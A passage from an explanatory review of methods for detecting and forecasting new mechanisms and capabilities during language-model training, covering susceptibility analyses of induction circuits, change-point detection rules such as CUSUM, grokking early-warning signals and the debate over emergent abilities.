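Baker and colleagues used a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile. Earlier work had found the model's induction circuit by other methods. Baker and colleagues built a matrix with a row for each sampled token and a column for each head, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in it.

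The largest pattern was nearly the same for every head. It separated the ends of words from their beginnings and accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, but it distinguished the induction circuit from the other heads. The five heads that scored positively on it were the two previous-token heads, the two induction heads and a fifth head that earlier work had also assigned to the circuit. This pattern appeared in all four models trained from different random seeds. A third pattern seemed to involve closing brackets, though less clearly.

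This is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect real mechanisms, but it gives no early warning, because Baker and colleagues computed the per-token values only at step 49,900. It also shows that an important mechanism can leave only a small trace. A monitor that tracked only the largest pattern would have missed the circuit, and someone who had never heard of induction might not have known how to interpret the second pattern.

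Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training in *Embryology of a Language Model*. (This is George Wang of Timaeus, not the Wang who studied stepwise token learning.) They averaged susceptibilities over tokens that complete a repeated phrase. The averages stayed small until around step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began rising fast at some point before step 10,000. The researchers also mapped the tokens at four checkpoints using UMAP, which places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. At step 9,000 the repeated phrases were still mixed in with other tokens, but by step 17,500 they had separated.

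The slow rise in susceptibilities from step 2,000 began several thousand steps before most of the change in the induction heads' copying score, which earlier measurements on this model put between roughly steps 9,000 and 17,500. A direct measure of how the induction heads connect to the previous-token heads also began to rise around step 2,000, so susceptibilities gave no earlier warning than a test designed for the circuit. The averages cover only tokens that the researchers had already classified as repeated phrases, and susceptibilities for other kinds of token were changing quickly over the same period. Wang and colleagues did not set an alarm rule or claim a lead time, and it is hard to say what rule would have flagged induction at step 2,000 without also flagging everything else.

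In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tracked a susceptibility in a network that predicts the motion of particles in a box. The susceptibility changed sign at the same time as the network became able to handle collisions, so this is a case of detecting the new ability, not forecasting it.

### Finding something nobody had named

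The embryology study also contains the best example so far of using susceptibilities to find an unexpected structure. After accounting for induction, Wang and colleagues found that the next most obvious change in their maps was in the spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks. By step 9,000, a group of these had split off from the rest. By the end of training, the group had rejoined the main body and stuck out from it like a fin, so they named it the "spacing fin". It consists of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens. Tokens closer to the edge of the fin follow more of them on average, and some at the edge come after hundreds of spaces.

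The researchers infer that the model has developed a way to tell spaces apart and count them, possibly spread over many heads, but they can't yet explain how it works. The split persisted when they changed a main setting of the mapping program, and the maps from all four seeds looked very similar. The fin may be so prominent because the model uses an unusual tokenizer with only 5,000 tokens, which often gives spaces a token of their own.

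Wang and colleagues found the fin after training. Nobody had suggested that the model would treat a space differently according to how many spaces came before it, but they had coloured the map by eight types of token, including spacing, which made the split easy to notice. A developer who drew the same maps during training might have spotted the separate group at the step-9,000 checkpoint, less than a fifth of the way through the run.

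Even then, the lead time would be undefined, because there was no ordinary test for counting spaces. The same problem will arise with any unanticipated mechanism, since someone has to work out what it does before anyone can measure when the behaviour began.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used clustering and relied less on looking at maps. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from 13 parts of the Pile, in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. They first removed the pattern common to all heads, which would otherwise have obscured the rest. They then linked each token to those with the most similar values and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens. They found 510 clusters that they could interpret, without starting from a list of skills or token types. One contains the 2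 in squared variables, another the commas in lists of email addresses, and a third the opening brackets of multiple-choice options.

Half of the clusters matched features found with a sparse autoencoder in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods use different information, one a model's activity and the other its response to disturbances. But the clusters and the features came from different models, so the unmatched half is hard to interpret. An unmatched cluster could be a mechanism not captured by the autoencoder, a difference between the models, or an accident of the clustering. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which counts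 against many of them being accidents.

This study gives no lead time either, because the sampling took place around a trained checkpoint. Its theory suggests how a warning might work, though. The response to a pattern in the data should be close to zero before the model has any structure for that pattern, and should grow as the structure forms. A monitor could look for clusters that appear between one checkpoint and the next. But even a very small model can have hundreds of clusters, so the monitor would also need a way to choose the few that a person should examine.

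### Changing the data to change the mechanism

If susceptibilities identify the tokens that a mechanism depends on, changing the weight of those tokens in the training loss should change the mechanism. Wang and Murfet tested this by retraining the 3-million-parameter model. They scored training tokens on the second pattern from the original model's susceptibilities and multiplied the loss on the tokens most associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models with each multiplier.

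With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With multipliers of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated phrases more strongly than in ordinary training. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with the largest multiplier often had three. This is causal evidence, which the maps and clusters can't provide. The result is less surprising than it may sound, because a model is unlikely to learn to copy repeated phrases if it gets no training signal from them, and a simple program that searched for repetition might have chosen much the same tokens. The experiment does confirm that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens. In smaller checks, Wang and Murfet also stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar fin for brackets and other delimiters.

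Their second experiment is closer to the problem of hidden mechanisms. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each parenthesis in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The training loss can't distinguish these two solutions, but the omitted strings can, because only models that count accept them.

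According to singular learning theory, when two solutions have equal loss, learning should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. The first kind, nearly nested strings with an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end, made the nesting solution more complex, as expected. When Wang and Murfet added more of these strings, all 100 retrained models ended up counting, and average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.004, compared with 0.310 for the original data.

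The second kind, strings with nearly equal counts, raised average accuracy to 0.497. Wang and Murfet intended this increase, but they expected the strings to produce it by raising the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, and much further for nesting. They suggest that the theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes as large as theirs. A susceptibility can therefore correctly predict the direction of an effect even when the explanation behind the prediction is wrong.

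Hitchcock and colleagues similarly used susceptibilities to predict that, for a model of random grids with a connected path from bottom to top, sparser grids would make the connection rule easier to learn. Models retrained on more of the sparser grids did learn it faster.

All of these interventions used measurements from models that had already been trained, so they could help a developer who plans to train again, but they give no advance warning during a run.

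### A test at a billion parameters

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, independently tested the underlying theory in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B and split the model into 144 components, with eight attention heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers. The model's task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They first identified a circuit of 26 components using only interventions on the network, so that they could compare the geometry with it.

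For each component they measured the Fisher trace, which adds up how sharply the model's predictions change as the component's parameters move. Close to a checkpoint, this curvature largely determines the LLC estimate. They measured causal effect by setting the component's output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed. They then tested whether the two quantities changed together from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the model's loss, weight size and training step. The median partial rank correlation over the components was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank.

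Most of this correlation seems to come from a trend shared across the model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect over all components, the correlation was 0.50. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26, so there is some information about individual components, but not much. A monitor based on the Fisher trace might show that causal effects were growing somewhere in the network, but it would be poor at showing where. On this evidence, it would also give no advance notice, because the 0.51 correlation compares changes over the same interval.

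The "gain Fisher" measures how sensitive the predictions are to slightly scaling a component's output up or down. It followed individual components much better, with a correlation of 0.97 against 0.12 for the model-wide trend. Scaling an output by a few percent is a mild version of removing it, so the close agreement is less remarkable than it looks. Still, the measure might be a practical choice for monitoring. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace's correlation with causal effect fell to 0.07.

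The test covers only one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates and causal effects ranked the components similarly on the artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues tested curvature and the LLC, not per-token susceptibilities, so the weak results for individual components don't directly contradict the work on induction. A susceptibility compares tokens with one another, which might remove some of the shared trend.

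### Do the samples stay close enough?

Ji and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that the sampler didn't stay near the checkpoint in their tests on Pythia-1B. It has to stay there because the LLC is a property of the region right around the checkpoint. With the standard software's settings and the smaller of two step sizes, 160 steps moved the weights by about three times their typical size. Every sampling run at these settings ended at weights where the model's predictions were no longer intact. At the smaller step size, most of the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

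This happens because noise dominates the sampler's steps. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping the weights within about 5 percent of their typical size would require raising γ, the strength of the pull back towards the checkpoint, from the standard 100 to roughly 700,000. At that strength, the slope of the loss hardly affects the sampler, so the draws reflect the pull and the noise instead of the data. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing random displacements themselves and using only those that left the predictions nearly unchanged.

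This matters most for large models, since researchers have already applied LLC estimates or related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. The implications for the 3-million-parameter results are less clear. Baker and colleagues used a γ of 300 and a larger step size. If the pull and the noise were the only forces, each weight would wander by about 0.06. Whether that is too far depends on the size of that model's weights.

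Baker and colleagues had already named sampling quality as their main limitation and acknowledged that the effect of the sampling settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood. The best defence of the method is probably that it works on induction, since samples of pure noise would not have led to the same circuit in four models or to the tokens that control its formation.

Ji and colleagues' results also offer some support. Their wide-ranging SGLD samples tracked the development of one bracket-related signal inside Pythia-1B, the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after the same adjustments. None of their strictly local measures did so. However, the samples matched only the overall course of training, and the correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.02. Samples that stray far from a checkpoint may therefore contain information about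 development without measuring what they should in theory. Repeating the induction analysis with samples that leave the model's predictions intact would show how much of the original result depends on samples straying far from the checkpoint.

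## Turning a curve into an alarm

A developer who plots losses and susceptibilities still has to decide when a bend in a curve marks a real change. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. An offline method takes the finished series and finds the times that best divide it into segments. Giving a warning during a run requires an online method, which decides at each checkpoint, using only the values up to that point, whether the series has changed.

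### Adding up small surprises

The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is among the oldest online methods, and factories still use it for quality control. Let x_t be the standardized loss drop at checkpoint t. This is how far the loss lies below the level that its earlier trend predicts, divided by its usual scatter. The rule keeps a running sum:

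S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

It raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, an invented series of five drops gives:

| Checkpoint | Standardized drop x_t | Running sum S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.2 (alarm) |

No single drop here is remarkable. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a value of 2.2 or more turns up by chance about once in 70 checkpoints. Three large values in a row are much rarer, and they add up in the sum. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and the floor at zero keeps the sum from going negative during a long quiet period, which would delay the detection of a real change. To catch rises in loss as well, a developer runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

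A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. With independent normal noise and k = 0.5, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 340 checkpoints at h = 4 and about every 940 at h = 5. If the loss falls by one standard deviation and stays there, the average delay before the alarm rises from about eight checkpoints to about ten.

The baseline is the difficult part in practice. A model's loss keeps falling during training, so the developer has to estimate the expected decline from past checkpoints. If that estimate adapts quickly, it will absorb a slow change before the sum can grow, but if it adapts slowly, an ordinary bend in the loss curve will set off the alarm.

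### Estimating the time since the last change

CUSUM gives a yes or no answer, while the method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a probability for each possible run length, which is the time since the last change. At each new observation, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and a "hazard function" gives the prior probability of a drop. If changes are equally likely at any time and come every 100 checkpoints on average, the hazard is always 1/100.

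The algorithm then compares how well each possible run length predicts the next value. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a new run has just begun. The next loss is surprising, and the old run gives it a probability density of 0.01, while a new run, which could start at almost any level, gives it 0.1. The probability of a new run rises to:

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 9 percent

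If the next loss is close to the surprising one, the new run will predict it well. If its density is 0.3 under the new run and 0.01 under the old one, the probability of the new run rises to about 75 percent. This would trigger an alarm set at 50 percent, but an alarm set at 99 percent would take longer. The developer therefore faces the same tradeoff between delay and false alarms as with CUSUM, but sets it through the hazard and the alarm probability.

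The method assumes that observations within a run are independent draws from one distribution, as *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out. A steadily falling loss breaks this assumption, and the algorithm might split a smooth decline into a series of false changes. A developer could subtract the expected decline first, but that brings back the baseline problem. Storage is a smaller obstacle. *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022) notes that the algorithm has to keep the probabilities of all run lengths so far. For a million series at the thousandth checkpoint, that is about a billion numbers, or a few gigabytes, whereas CUSUM needs one number per series.

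### A million curves at once

A rule that works well on one curve can be useless on a million. If each series has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, a million series over 1,000 checkpoints will produce:

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000 false alarms

The CUSUM rule with h = 4 would give about 3,000 false alarms at every checkpoint. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in a million takes a threshold of about 12, and detecting a fall of one standard deviation then takes 24 checkpoints on average. To expect only one false alarm in the whole run, the developer needs a threshold of about 19, which raises the average delay to 38 checkpoints. On the Pythia models, whose checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, that would be more than a quarter of the run. Detecting a fall of three standard deviations at that threshold would take about eight checkpoints. These figures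 assume normal noise, but the loss on a single token probably has more extreme values, so the real thresholds would have to be higher.

Grouping tokens reduces both the number of series to watch and the noise in each. If the losses of 100 tokens each fall by half a standard deviation, the change is far too small to notice in any one token. If their noise is independent, the standard deviation of their average is a tenth as large, so the same fall amounts to five standard deviations. But if the noise of any two tokens has a correlation of just 0.05, the fall amounts to only about two. Subtracting the average movement of the whole probe set removes some of this shared noise.

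A developer could fix the groups in advance by grammar or subject matter, or use clusters from an earlier model. If each of the 510 clusters from the Pythia susceptibility study were tested at 1,000 checkpoints, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per test would give about 0.5 false alarms on average. However, a new mechanism may go unnoticed if it affects only a few tokens in each of many existing groups.

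A developer can also wait for alarms and then look for what the tokens with alarms have in common. Suppose each token has a loose threshold with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, so a million tokens give about 1,000 false alarms at a checkpoint. If 200 of those tokens complete a repeated name, they would give about 0.2 false alarms on average. Ten alarms among them would be overwhelming evidence of a real change, even after checking thousands of possible groups. The ten must come from different documents, though, because tokens in the same document tend to change together. It's also safer to find the pattern in one half of the probe set and count the alarms in the other half, since a group chosen because its tokens changed will always seem to have changed.

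### Working out what a group has in common

An alarm on a group of tokens shows only that their loss has changed. To find out why, an engineer would read the tokens in context, starting with those whose loss changed most, and compare them with similar tokens whose loss stayed the same. Suppose the group consists of the last pieces of surnames. If the loss fell on second mentions but not on first ones, the drop depends more on repetition than on the names themselves.

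The model might have learned these particular surnames better, or it might have learned to copy. To find out which, the engineer can write new passages with invented surnames and run them through the checkpoints before and after the alarm. If the loss on repeated invented names also fell, the model has learned to copy. This test matters because people can find a theme in almost any list of 20 examples. It needs only two checkpoints and a few hundred short texts.

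### Detectors tried on training runs

Three methods from 2023 and 2024 divide training into stages without testing for a particular skill, but the researchers applied each one to runs that had already finished.

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC, which measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters, at many checkpoints of two small transformers, one trained on text and one on linear regression problems. They placed stage boundaries where the LLC curve levelled off. In the text model, the stages matched recognizable steps, from learning common word pairs to learning longer phrases and then forming the parts of the induction circuit. But an engineer can't tell that a noisy curve has levelled off until some time afterwards. A version run during training would therefore mark each boundary late, when the next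 stage had already begun and its behaviour might already be forming.

*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model to describe training. The model assumes that a run moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values of measurable quantities such as the size of the weights. Hu and colleagues fitted it to complete runs from many random seeds and found "detour" states, which only some runs passed through and which were associated with slower learning. A developer could fit such a model to old runs and use it to label the states of a new run during training. This would detect known detours, but the model would have no label for a state that no earlier run had visited.

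Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, measured the distance between the distributions of text that a model produces on either side of a possible change point. They looked for change points across prompts, sampling temperatures and Pythia's saved checkpoints. Of the three methods, this is the easiest to adapt for use during training, because comparing a checkpoint with the previous one requires no later data, but it needs prompts that bring out the new behaviour. It can detect a change but is unlikely to forecast one, because the distance grows only once the model behaves differently.

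One method did run online, but its purpose was to detect changes of task. In *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020) trained networks on a sequence of tasks without marking where each task began. Their algorithm keeps an old checkpoint, scores all later data with it, and tests whether the scores shift. Because the checkpoint is fixed, a shift must come from the data. A probe set keeps the text fixed instead, so a shift must come from the model. A developer who sees the batch loss jump could use both to find out whether the data or the model has changed.

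Titsias and colleagues also limit the chance of any false alarm between two real changes by giving each successive test a smaller share of a fixed total. With a total of 5 percent and their usual setting, the first test gets 0.05 percent and each later one gets 1 percent less than the one before. This limit relies on the scores being independent and normally distributed. The tests also become less sensitive the longer they go without a change, and by the thousandth test the permitted chance of a false alarm is about two in a hundred million.

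### Grokking and its warning signals

The boldest claims of advance warning concern grokking. In a typical experiment, a small transformer learns addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after division by 97. The model gets every training example right within a few hundred steps, but its accuracy on new examples jumps to nearly 100 percent only thousands of steps later. Grokking usually depends on weight decay, a constant pull of the weights towards zero, which favours the general solution over memorized answers. Accuracy on the training data is already perfect long before the jump, so it can't provide a warning.

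Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, looks for a sign in the curvature of the loss, using a measure of how much the order of two training steps matters, called the commutator defect. The software trains on batch A and then B, then returns to the same starting point and trains in the reverse order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the two step lengths.

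Here is an invented example with a single weight w, starting at 1, and a learning rate of 0.1. Batch B always has a slope of 1. Batch A has a slope of 1 at the start, but the slope changes as w moves:

| How fast A's slope changes | A then B ends at | B then A ends at | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| By 1 per unit of w | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1 |
| By 5 per unit of w | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5 |

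The defect grows with the curvature of the loss. Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level. Apart from the choice of these numbers, the rule uses no data from later in the run.

Xu trained models with about 290,000 parameters on six arithmetic operations, and the models grokked on four of them. In all 12 runs on those four, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before the model reached 90 percent accuracy on new examples. The average lead was 1,117 steps, and grokking took roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps. Xu's follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extended this to two other tasks. In SCAN, a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply parentheses are nested.

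There is some evidence that the curvature plays a causal role. When Xu partly suppressed the gradient outside the few directions in which the weights mostly move, grokking on arithmetic came 600 to 800 steps later at the strongest partial setting, while restricting the gradient to random directions at intermediate strengths changed the timing by less than 50 steps. Complete suppression prevented grokking, but so did complete restriction to random directions, so that result is weak evidence for a causal role. Adding extra curvature had no effect on arithmetic. It roughly halved the time to grokking on Dyck, and on SCAN a small amount helped while a large amount prevented grokking within the training budget.

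### From an alarm to a date

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* proposes measuring the defect every 100 to 500 steps and says that, after a spike, generalization is likely to follow within a predictable window. The individual runs don't support the second part. The runs below differ only in their random seed within each task:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokking at step | Lead |
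|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 | 23,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 | 15,500 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 |

The Dyck runs with earlier alarms grokked later. Two of the SCAN runs had alarms at the same step, but one took four times as long to grok as the other.

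The predictable window is supposed to come from a power law. For SCAN, the fitted formula is:

lead ≈ 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

The formula fits very well, with an R² of 0.99, but largely because the lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step, and the alarm step is small in most runs. The formula therefore mostly relates the grokking step to itself. When the alarm goes off, a developer knows only the alarm step. For an alarm at step 1,000, the formula gives two possible grokking steps, about 2,600 and about 33,000. The three SCAN runs with an alarm at that step, which used different learning rates, grokked at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

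The leads also depend heavily on the definition of grokking. The main Dyck results require 98 percent accuracy at three evaluations in a row. By that standard, the three runs at a learning rate of 0.001 had leads of 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps. A later analysis of the same runs counts the first evaluation with 95 percent accuracy as grokking, which shrinks the leads to 400, 1,200 and 800 steps. Measurements were 100 steps apart and all three alarms came at step 200, no later than the third measurement. The rule uses the first three measurements to set its baseline. An alarm this early may just mark the end of the model's first few hundred steps.

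Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, make a more direct attempt at a date. They measure how evenly a model's internal activity is spread over its possible directions. If p_1 to p_d are the shares of the variance in d directions, the normalized spectral entropy is:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + ... + p_d ln p_d) / ln d

The entropy is 1 if all directions have equal shares and 0 if one direction has the entire share. With four directions and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.68. In ten runs of a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, the entropy fell as the model approached grokking. An alarm triggered by a rapid fall in entropy went off before grokking in all ten runs, with an average lead of 1,020 steps out of a wait of 14,360.

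For the forecast, Truong and colleagues use the gap between the current entropy and a critical value of 0.609:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, this predicts grokking in about 4,700 steps. The paper's 95 percent prediction interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so grokking could come at once or in more than 10,000 steps. The headline error of 4.1 percent applies to the forecast one step before grokking, when a forecast is no longer useful. The paper also reports an average warning of 12,370 steps, but it counts from when the forecast first came within 20 percent of the true value, which nobody could have known during the run.

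The critical value, 0.609, has a similar problem because it is the average entropy at the moment of grokking. Truong and colleagues say that every model's entropy falls below this value before the model generalizes, but in a repeat of the experiment with five seeds, three models had a higher entropy when they grokked. The value also differs between tasks (it was 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects), so a developer would need at least one finished run to calibrate the forecast for a new task. The alarm for a rapid fall in entropy came before grokking in only five of the ten permutation runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to a detection window that was too long for runs that grokked so quickly.

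### Runs that never grok

An alarm that comes before every success may still not help predict success, so researchers also have to count the alarms in runs that fail. In Xu's first study, the defect grew to between 30 and 50 times its early level on the two operations that never grokked, well past the tenfold mark. If the alarm went off in all six of those runs as well as in the 12 that grokked, then 12 of 18 alarms were followed by grokking. The same share of all runs grokked, so the alarm would not have helped predict which ones would.

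The final size of the defect does separate the two groups. It grew at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked and at most 47-fold on the operations that didn't, so a 100-fold threshold would have sorted these runs perfectly. But it would have raised the alarm later, and Xu decided against this reading because the two groups' curves overlap early and separate only in retrospect. Without weight decay, the defect also accelerated comparably on the four operations that normally grok, but those runs generally didn't generalize.

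The follow-up reports "no false positives" among six control runs without weight decay, but this means that none of the controls grokked. A false positive would be a control that set off the alarm. The alarm missed one SCAN run, which grokked at step 2,500.

Another signal in Xu's first study seems to separate the groups better. It is the gap in strength between the second and third strongest directions in the model's recent weight updates. This gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay, by about 40-fold on average, and in only one of the 12 runs without it. That run also grokked eventually, at step 41,700. But a developer already knows whether a run uses weight decay, so a harder test would be the two operations that fail even with weight decay. Xu also measured the shrinkage up to the known grokking step, so the result doesn't show that the signal works during training,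 when that step is unknown. A related gap in the attention weights is less consistent. It narrowed before grokking in arithmetic but after it on SCAN and Dyck.

Spectral entropy can fall below its supposed critical value without the network learning to generalize. Truong and colleagues trained a network without attention on a smaller version of the addition task. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the critical value, yet its accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

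Ping Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, reports a signal that separates successful runs from failures 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. The method treats the gradient like stress in an earthquake model. Large entries spill over onto their neighbours in a random network, and the method measures the size of the resulting cascades. The signal is the rate at which the largest cascade grows with model size, so computing it requires models of several sizes. It crosses 1 at grokking when Wang aligns the runs by their known grokking times, but the crossing disappears when the signal is plotted against ordinary training time. The direction of the crossing also depends on the task, with the signal falling through 1 for addition and rising through it for a simple logic problem.

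Xu concluded that the three available signals "do not combine into a predictive composite diagnostic". One was the same in every run, another was too noisy, and the third, the size of the defect, separated the groups only afterwards. Xu suggests that measurements close to the current weights may not be enough. They can show that the shape of the loss is changing nearby, but whether the model generalizes probably also depends on whether a simpler solution exists farther away and how strongly weight decay pulls the model towards it.

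## New capabilities: does likelihood move before the test score?

Developers usually look for a new capability by testing the model and counting its right answers. While the model lacks the skill, this score stays at zero or at the level of guessing, so it gives no early warning. Developers could also record the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, whether or not it would produce that answer. If the likelihood starts to rise while the score is still flat, it could serve as a warning.

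Much of the published argument about sudden capabilities compares finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. A developer in the middle of a run, by contrast, has one model of one size and wants to know what it will do over the next 10,000 steps. A skill that builds up slowly within every run can still look sudden across sizes if each model in the comparison is ten times as large as the last. Conversely, if every run learns the skill in one jump, but at a random time, the average over many runs can rise smoothly with size.

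### How a smooth improvement gives a sudden score

Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and the grader accepts only an exact match. If the model gives each correct token probability p, given the correct tokens before it, and samples from these probabilities, it will produce the correct answer with probability p^10.

| Probability of each right token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer right |
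|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The loss falls by 0.64 nats from the first row to the last, and nearly three quarters of that fall comes before the score reaches 11 percent. A model in the first row has a 90 percent chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 such questions. A developer who followed only the score would see it stay flat for a long time and then climb steeply.

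The loss gives this early notice only if the difficulty is spread across many tokens. If a model assigns probability 0.99 to each of nine tokens in an answer and 0.01 to the tenth, it gets the answer right 0.9 percent of the time, with an average loss of 0.47 nats per token. Ten tokens at about 0.625 each give the same score and average loss, but then the model can improve a little on every token. In the first case, nearly all the loss comes from the one hard token. If the model learns that token suddenly, the likelihood of the answer will jump at the same time as the score.

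### The dispute over emergence

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that emergent abilities might be an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. When they replotted published results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth trends across model sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that they did not rule out some jumps being real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, reports that 8 percent of the datasets with the sharpest jumps stayed emergent in the 2023 analysis of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks.

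Their claim was about predictability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they did not reject all-or-nothing scores or say that continuous ones are better. This matters for safety, because someone who needs a working exploit gets little from a program with eight of its ten steps right. The model's usefulness to that person really does jump, even if a developer could have predicted it.

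In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps that remained under continuous measures. Some of their evidence comes from within training runs. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Scores improved from the beginning on eight of their 12 tests. The other four were exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the overall pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2, then gradually improved. On the exam questions, the probability of the right option also began to rise only after the loss fell below about 2.2.

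Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. Du and colleagues caution that a lower Brier score doesn't always mean a better model. For example, on questions with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. The second model is less overconfident but no better at picking the right answer, so an alarm based on the Brier score could go off even if the model has gained no new ability.

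The threshold might be useful as a warning, because the overall loss falls smoothly enough for a developer to estimate when it will reach 2.2. But somebody has to find the threshold in an earlier run first. Du and colleagues found theirs with one data mixture, one tokenizer and one architecture, and there is no reason to expect the same number for another combination.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on how the right option compares with a few particular wrong ones, so a forecaster has to predict the wrong options' probabilities too. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.04 and the strongest wrong one 0.05. If both double, the model still answers wrongly, even though the right answer's likelihood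 has risen. If instead the wrong option falls to 0.03 and nothing else changes, the model answers correctly with no change in the right answer's likelihood.

The question remains open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps in performance but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such jumps as contested.

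### Forecasts from small models

Developers already use likelihoods to choose training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. They measured how often small models correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better billion-parameter model. Ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they ranked by the likelihood the models gave the right answer instead, much smaller experiments, using 0.01 percent of the large model's compute, passed 80 percent on several benchmarks.

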